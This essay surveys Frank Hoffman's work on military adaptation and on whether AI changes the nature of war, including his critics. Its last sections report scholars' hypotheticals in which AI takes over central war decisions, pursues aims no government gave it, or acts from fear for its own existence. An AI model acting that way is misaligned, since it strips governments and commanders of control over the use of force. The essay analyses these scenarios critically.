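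Hoffman returned to hybrid warfare in July 2024. *The Future of Hybrid Warfare* (Hoffman, Neumeyer and Jensen, 2024) urged NATO to build the concept into its plans for deterrence and defense, starting with resilience, the ability of its members to withstand an attack and keep functioning. In 2017 Hoffman had carefully distinguished NATO's broad version of the concept from his own.

He retired from the university that year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute now describes him as an independent scholar and lists him on its Board of Advisors. He is also a senior non-resident fellow at the University of South Florida's Global and National Security Institute and a senior associate fellow at RUSI.

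Some web pages still place him at the National Defense University, including out-of-date biographies at RUSI and the Institute for National Strategic Studies. RUSI's page lists *Mars Adapting* as forthcoming, although it came out in 2021, and the institute's page lists articles from 2021 and 2022 as forthcoming.

In his June 2026 essay on statecraft, Hoffman predicted that the administration would not examine its failures in Iran candidly, because doing so would hurt officials' pride and might lead to accountability.

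## How did he come to write about AI and war?

During his years at the National Defense University, Hoffman studied how armed forces change while fighting. He earned a doctorate on the subject in 2015 from the War Studies Department of King's College London. *Military Innovation Studies*, a survey of the field, cites his thesis, *Learning While Under Fire*. He credits Theo Farrell with helping him. Farrell had studied how British troops improved during their campaign in Helmand, Afghanistan, and had listed outside pressures that shape military change, such as domestic politics and alliances. Hoffman concentrated on the traits of the armed service itself.

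### Mars Adapting

Hoffman (2021) also used this research in his book *Mars Adapting*, which asks why some services adapt to a war faster than others. He borrowed organizational learning theory from business research. The theory holds that a company survives by reviewing its own performance and changing what it does. Kuehn (2021), in *Adaptation and the School of War*, listed the four steps of the learning cycle that Hoffman based on this theory: inquire, interpret, investigate, and integrate and institutionalize. For example, if a submarine captain reports that his torpedoes hit ships but fail to explode, officers have to work out whether the crew or the weapon is at fault, somebody has to test a repair, and the navy then has to fix every torpedo it owns.

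Hoffman calls a service's ability to get through this cycle its organizational learning capacity. It depends on leadership, organizational culture, learning mechanisms such as after-action reviews, and dissemination mechanisms such as training and doctrine. He looked for these traits in four American campaigns:

- **Submarines in the Second World War.** The Navy started with faulty torpedoes and little interest in sinking merchant ships, but reports and experiments from the crews helped it to strangle Japan's shipping.
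- **The Air Force in Korea.** Its leaders thought mainly about bombers, so fighter and attack pilots in the theater drove most of the changes.
- **The Army in Vietnam.** It adapted its tactics, but more slowly than the enemy, and mostly in ways that reinforced its reliance on firepower.
- **The Marines in Iraq.** Around Fallujah they learned quickly from their mistakes and spread the new methods, although the Corps had forgotten much of what it knew after Vietnam.

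Military services have the most trouble absorbing lessons that conflict with their idea of their own job. The Dutch officer Martijn van der Vorm pointed out in *Learning in Conflict #Reviewing Mars Adapting*, published in The Strategy Bridge, that such lessons could even require outside intervention, as when the military bought mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq.

Wavell Room's *#WavellReviews "Mars Adapting"* criticized Hoffman for comparing the four traits without judging which matters most. That is a serious gap for a commander who can fix only one, but four cases, all American, are probably too few to settle the question.

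### From adaptation to AI

Hoffman connected learning in war with AI before his book *Mars Adapting* came out. In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, an article for the winter 2017–18 issue of the Army War College journal *Parameters*, he called warfare "an exercise in organizational learning and adaptation". He expected AI systems to update their own programming after each engagement and to spread the experience faster than people can. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the adaptations in *Mars Adapting* took 18 to 24 months to reach the battlefield, and Hoffman ended the book by warning that technologies such as AI were speeding up combat and would force services to adapt faster. AI can therefore help a service learn while leaving it less time to do so. In 2026 he pointed to Ukraine, where both sides race to adapt, as the kind of contest that automated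 data collection could speed up.

His own Vietnam chapter suggests a limit to this. The Army had plenty of after-action reports, but it judged operations by the standards of conventional war, which had little to do with the war it was fighting. Software that updated itself from those reports would have spread the wrong lesson faster.

Hoffman's time on James Mattis's staff, and a job he may have held under Robert Work, may also have drawn him to AI, but that is an inference from the order of events. He quoted Work in *Parameters* and Mattis's National Defense Strategy in a talk later in 2018, which shows that he knew both men's views but not that either job led him to the subject.

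### The seventh military revolution

The *Parameters* article starts from a list by the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray. They identified five military revolutions, upheavals beyond anyone's control that "recast society and the state as well as military organizations", and saw the Information Age as a sixth in progress. Hoffman expanded their table and added another row.

| Revolution | What Hoffman associates with it |
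|---|---|
| 1. Westphalian system of states | Taxes and banking to pay for wars, professional armies |
| 2. French Revolution | National mobilization, conscription, mass armies |
| 3. Industrial Revolution | Mass production and standardization |
| 4. The two World Wars | Combined arms, armored warfare, aircraft carriers, bombers, jets |
| 5. Nuclear revolution | Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles |
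| 6. Information revolution | Instant global communications, imagery, extremists mobilizing followers online |
| 7. Autonomous revolution | Autonomous weapons, robot swarms, self-organizing defenses, big data, machine learning |

He used "autonomous" to describe a system that can choose among courses of action to reach a goal, using its own understanding of the situation. He took this definition from a Pentagon advisory board. He acknowledged that weapons with some autonomy were old. Germany had a torpedo in the Second World War that homed in on sound, and American missile defenses already had some autonomy built into their controls. Machine learning was the new element, and he gave the example of a program that started with only the rules of the board game Go, played against itself for three days, and then beat the best human players with moves they found unorthodox.

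Knox and Murray define military revolutions as unforeseeable, so it is odd for Hoffman to announce a seventh in advance. He later called the idea "my own thought experiment". His row for the seventh revolution also lists only weapons and software, although a military revolution must change society too. He takes his argument that AI will change society from Clausewitz.

### Does AI change the nature of war?

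In 2017 Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, told an AI conference that he was starting to believe "very, very deeply" that AI would change the nature of war. Murray, one of the two historians who drew up the list of revolutions, thought this impossible. He considered confusion and friction part of war's nature, and argued that no amount of computing power could predict how an enemy would adapt.

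Hoffman looked for an answer in Clausewitz's trinity, the three forces that interact in every war: passion, meaning hatred and enmity; chance, which includes the commander's talent for dealing with the unexpected; and reasoned policy, which gives the war its purpose. Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, because the balance among the forces is never fixed. Hoffman adopted the Clausewitz scholar Antulio Echevarria's view that new weapons can raise or lower the violence or uncertainty in war but will probably never eliminate either. In this view, war's nature can change in degree, but all three forces remain.

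He also pointed out that in the standard English edition, war is like a chameleon that "slightly adapts its characteristics" to each case, while in the German text it somewhat alters its *nature*. The German wording suits Hoffman's argument better.

Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "nature". Hoffman agrees with Murray that AI will not remove any of war's ingredients, but if "nature" also includes their proportions, he agrees with Work. He concluded that AI would change war's nature, but that politically directed violence would remain its "most enduring aspect". This was a real shift from 2007, when he had called talk of a changing nature delusional. By the broader definition, though, the French Revolution also changed war's nature, since mass conscription brought popular passion into it on a new scale, so AI would be another large change of a familiar kind.

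### Passion, chance and policy

In November 2018 Hoffman discussed the three forces one by one in a talk at West Point, the US Army's academy. The published version is *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*.

He associated passion mainly with the population. He expected governments to use AI to target their own people with messages that calm or inflame them, and enemies to target those people too. Automation would make propaganda faster, more frequent and better tailored to each reader. Robots might make the public pay less attention to a war by putting fewer of their sons and daughters at risk, so leaders could start one over minor interests with little political risk and, as he had written in *Parameters*, keep it going longer. He also thought the public might come to see any human casualties as proof that policy had failed. Both can happen together,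 because a government could find it easier to send machines and harder to send people. Hoffman worried about how this would affect soldiers, whose professional standing rests partly on accepting danger.

On chance, he expected AI to give headquarters clearer intelligence and to reduce human bias. He had also written in *Parameters* that machines would not suffer from fear or fatigue. But machines break down, algorithms degrade, and a system that keeps learning may drift from what its makers intended. The enemy can also corrupt the data, and a headquarters that trusts that data may miscalculate badly because it believes it is well informed.

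Clausewitz prized *coup d'oeil*, a commander's ability to grasp at once what others would see only after long study, and he thought no scientific apparatus could produce it. Hoffman suggested that Clausewitz might turn out to be wrong. He imagined a "cyber d'oeil", in which software supports the commander's intuition with data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Hoffman proposed a "System 3" in which people and machines work together to combine the strengths of both. He admitted that nobody yet knew enough about how to educate officers for it.

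His conclusion is most open to challenge on policy. Cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles leave leaders so little time that they have to delegate decisions in advance. *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are* (Hoffman, 2018) describes a ship's operator who nominally supervises the defensive weapons but cannot react quickly enough to a swarm, so the crew's lives depend on an algorithm. At West Point, Hoffman asked whether this kind of human supervision was "a nice ethical artifact that is fatal in future contests".

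He did not settle whether so much delegation would take political direction out of war. He did not expect governments to let an algorithm decide whether to go to war, and he thought a human would direct the fight "at some level". This is convincing for a ship defending itself, since political leaders can approve the rules beforehand, but less so for a crisis in which two automated forces react to each other within seconds, because leaders who approved each rule separately could still end up in a larger war than they chose.

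*Winter Isn't Coming* was Hoffman's review of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official. Scharre suggested norms on the role of human judgment in killing. Hoffman recommended the book but thought Scharre had neglected the opportunities. He asked, without answering, what would happen if a rival with no such scruples gained superiority in AI, and whether people should let machines make moral decisions even if the machines could make them well.

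### Later articles and essays

In his 2019 article for the journal *Orbis*, *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Hoffman wrote that war's nature was largely enduring but "not immutable". He saw AI as a new source of rational calculation that would alter the balance of Clausewitz's trinity, and thought it might deserve recognition decades later as a new element of war.

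After ChatGPT and similar systems appeared, he returned to the question with a co-author, Axel D'Amelio. In *AI's impact on war's enduring nature*, printed in the first *Orbis* issue of 2024, Hoffman and D'Amelio (2023) concluded that AI would affect war's nature to a degree without substantially altering it. This is compatible with his earlier position but more cautious in emphasis, even though AI had improved remarkably in between.

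He kept writing on the subject after leaving the university. *Human, Machine, War* (Hoffman, 2025), his review of a book on combining minds and technology, begins with the familiar criticism that the American military puts expensive technology ahead of other factors. He and Mattis made much the same criticism in 2005.

In *AI and Critical Thinking*, published in February 2026, Hoffman (2026) worried that students who lean on chatbots would become officers with "flabby thinking", less able to question a machine's output. He cited a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that linked chatbot use to weaker critical reflection, and a smaller one from MIT with similar results, but accepted that the question needed more research. He still expected AI to help commanders compare possible plans, alert them when a key assumption no longer holds, and provide counterarguments when a staff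 has settled on one view. Those counterarguments could be valuable in a hierarchy where juniors defer to rank. But somebody would still have to judge whether they are right, which takes the skill he fears officers are losing.

In June, Hoffman (2026) returned to the theory in *The Pentagonian Test*. He argued that Clausewitz had left out the material side of war, and that technology and economics should be added to his trinity of passion, chance and policy to make five forces. Clausewitz lived before large-scale industry, when military technology changed slowly, and he used wrestling to illustrate that fighting does not require weapons. In Hoffman's view, a theory is useless if it ignores how states pay for wars and produce the means to fight them, just as it would be if it left out any part of the trinity.

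A defender of Clausewitz could answer that money and weapons affect how people fight and who wins but aren't what makes something a war, since people can wage war with clubs. Hoffman's five forces work better as a list of what a strategist must consider than as a definition of war. They also differ from what he suggested in 2019, which was that AI might one day become a new element because it would change how war works. In 2026 he added technology in general, mainly because he thought the original theory was incomplete.

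### How the forecast has held up

Hoffman gave three versions of his timetable within about a year. In *Parameters* he wrote that "deep-learning AI" was at least a decade away. That was already wrong, because the Go program mentioned in the same article used deep learning. In May 2018 he again said at least a decade, but apparently about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think and learn as people do. At West Point that November he said that autonomy beyond narrow, task-specific applications was "at least a decade or two away".

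The West Point version put the earliest date in late 2028, which proved too late for software. By 2026, AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of steps toward a goal, were doing programming, research and many other kinds of work with the same general-purpose models. The forecast is harder to judge for weapons. A robot that could handle whatever it met in a city under attack would also need dependable machinery and sensors. Hoffman's 2026 examples of AI already producing results in war are intelligence and targeting, which are more limited tasks.

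His February essay does not fit the old timetable. He wrote of "functional agentic systems" and agreed that armed forces faced a shift from tools that assist people to agents that pursue campaign objectives alongside them. Such objectives are much broader than narrow tasks. He still called the state of the art "fragile or jagged", meaning that AI does some things very well and fails unexpectedly at others, and he wanted the human commander to remain the dominant partner.

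His expectation that AI would support commanders rather than replace them has held up better. In *Fighting with Data*, a study from the Army War College's press, Pfaff (2026) found that AI-enabled command systems speed up a staff's existing work and also redistribute thinking between people and machines, including the collection and interpretation of information that staffs used to do by hand.

### Critics and the argument from general intelligence

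Some critics think even this expects too much of AI. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, whose notes cite Hoffman's *Parameters* article several times, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argued that command requires abduction, or reasoning from incomplete evidence to the most likely explanation. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalizing from past examples, and they thought no amount of data or computing power could turn induction into abduction. That is hard to maintain now that AI agents routinely find faults in software, which involves working back from a symptom to its probable cause. War is still harder than debugging, because the enemy tries to make the evidence misleading.

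According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), a review of the sociologist Anthony King's book *AI, Automation, and War*, King interviewed 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel and concluded that both the fear and the hope of full autonomy were misplaced. He also rejected "human-machine teaming" because it puts weapons on an equal footing with people. Hoffman uses the term, but he insists that the human partner be dominant, which meets part of King's objection.

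Others argue that Hoffman's conclusion is too conservative for future AI. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, considered an AI that takes over central decisions and disrupts war itself. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, examined the same trinity as Hoffman and accepted that existing AI does not change war's nature, then asked what would happen if an AI became conscious and far more intelligent than people.

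Two perfectly rational AI commanders might calculate who would win a battle and destroy their own forces accordingly, without fighting. An AI with nearly perfect knowledge would meet almost no friction, so chance would play almost no part. If people controlled a superintelligent AI that was not conscious, each side would have to prepare for a relentless attack, and policy would have less influence once the fighting began. Passion might be the only force to survive, perhaps as an AI's fear for its own existence. Compagnoni concluded that wars between such AIs would have their own nature, and that AIs could also change the nature of human wars by taking part in them.

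The argument about chance is the weaker part. Compagnoni conceded that perfect knowledge is impossible, and Hoffman had already explained that machines would still surprise each other because both sides have flaws and each can feed the other false information. Making both sides more intelligent would not remove that problem, since a cleverer enemy is also harder to predict.

The argument about policy is stronger, and it does not require an AI to be conscious, only to pursue aims that no government gave it and be able to use force for them. Hoffman claimed that war will remain an instrument of policy "as long as humans are responsible for directing war", writing the code and maintaining the machines. AI agents already write code. If they also took over directing a war, Hoffman's condition would no longer hold, and his theory would give him no reason to deny that war's nature had changed.
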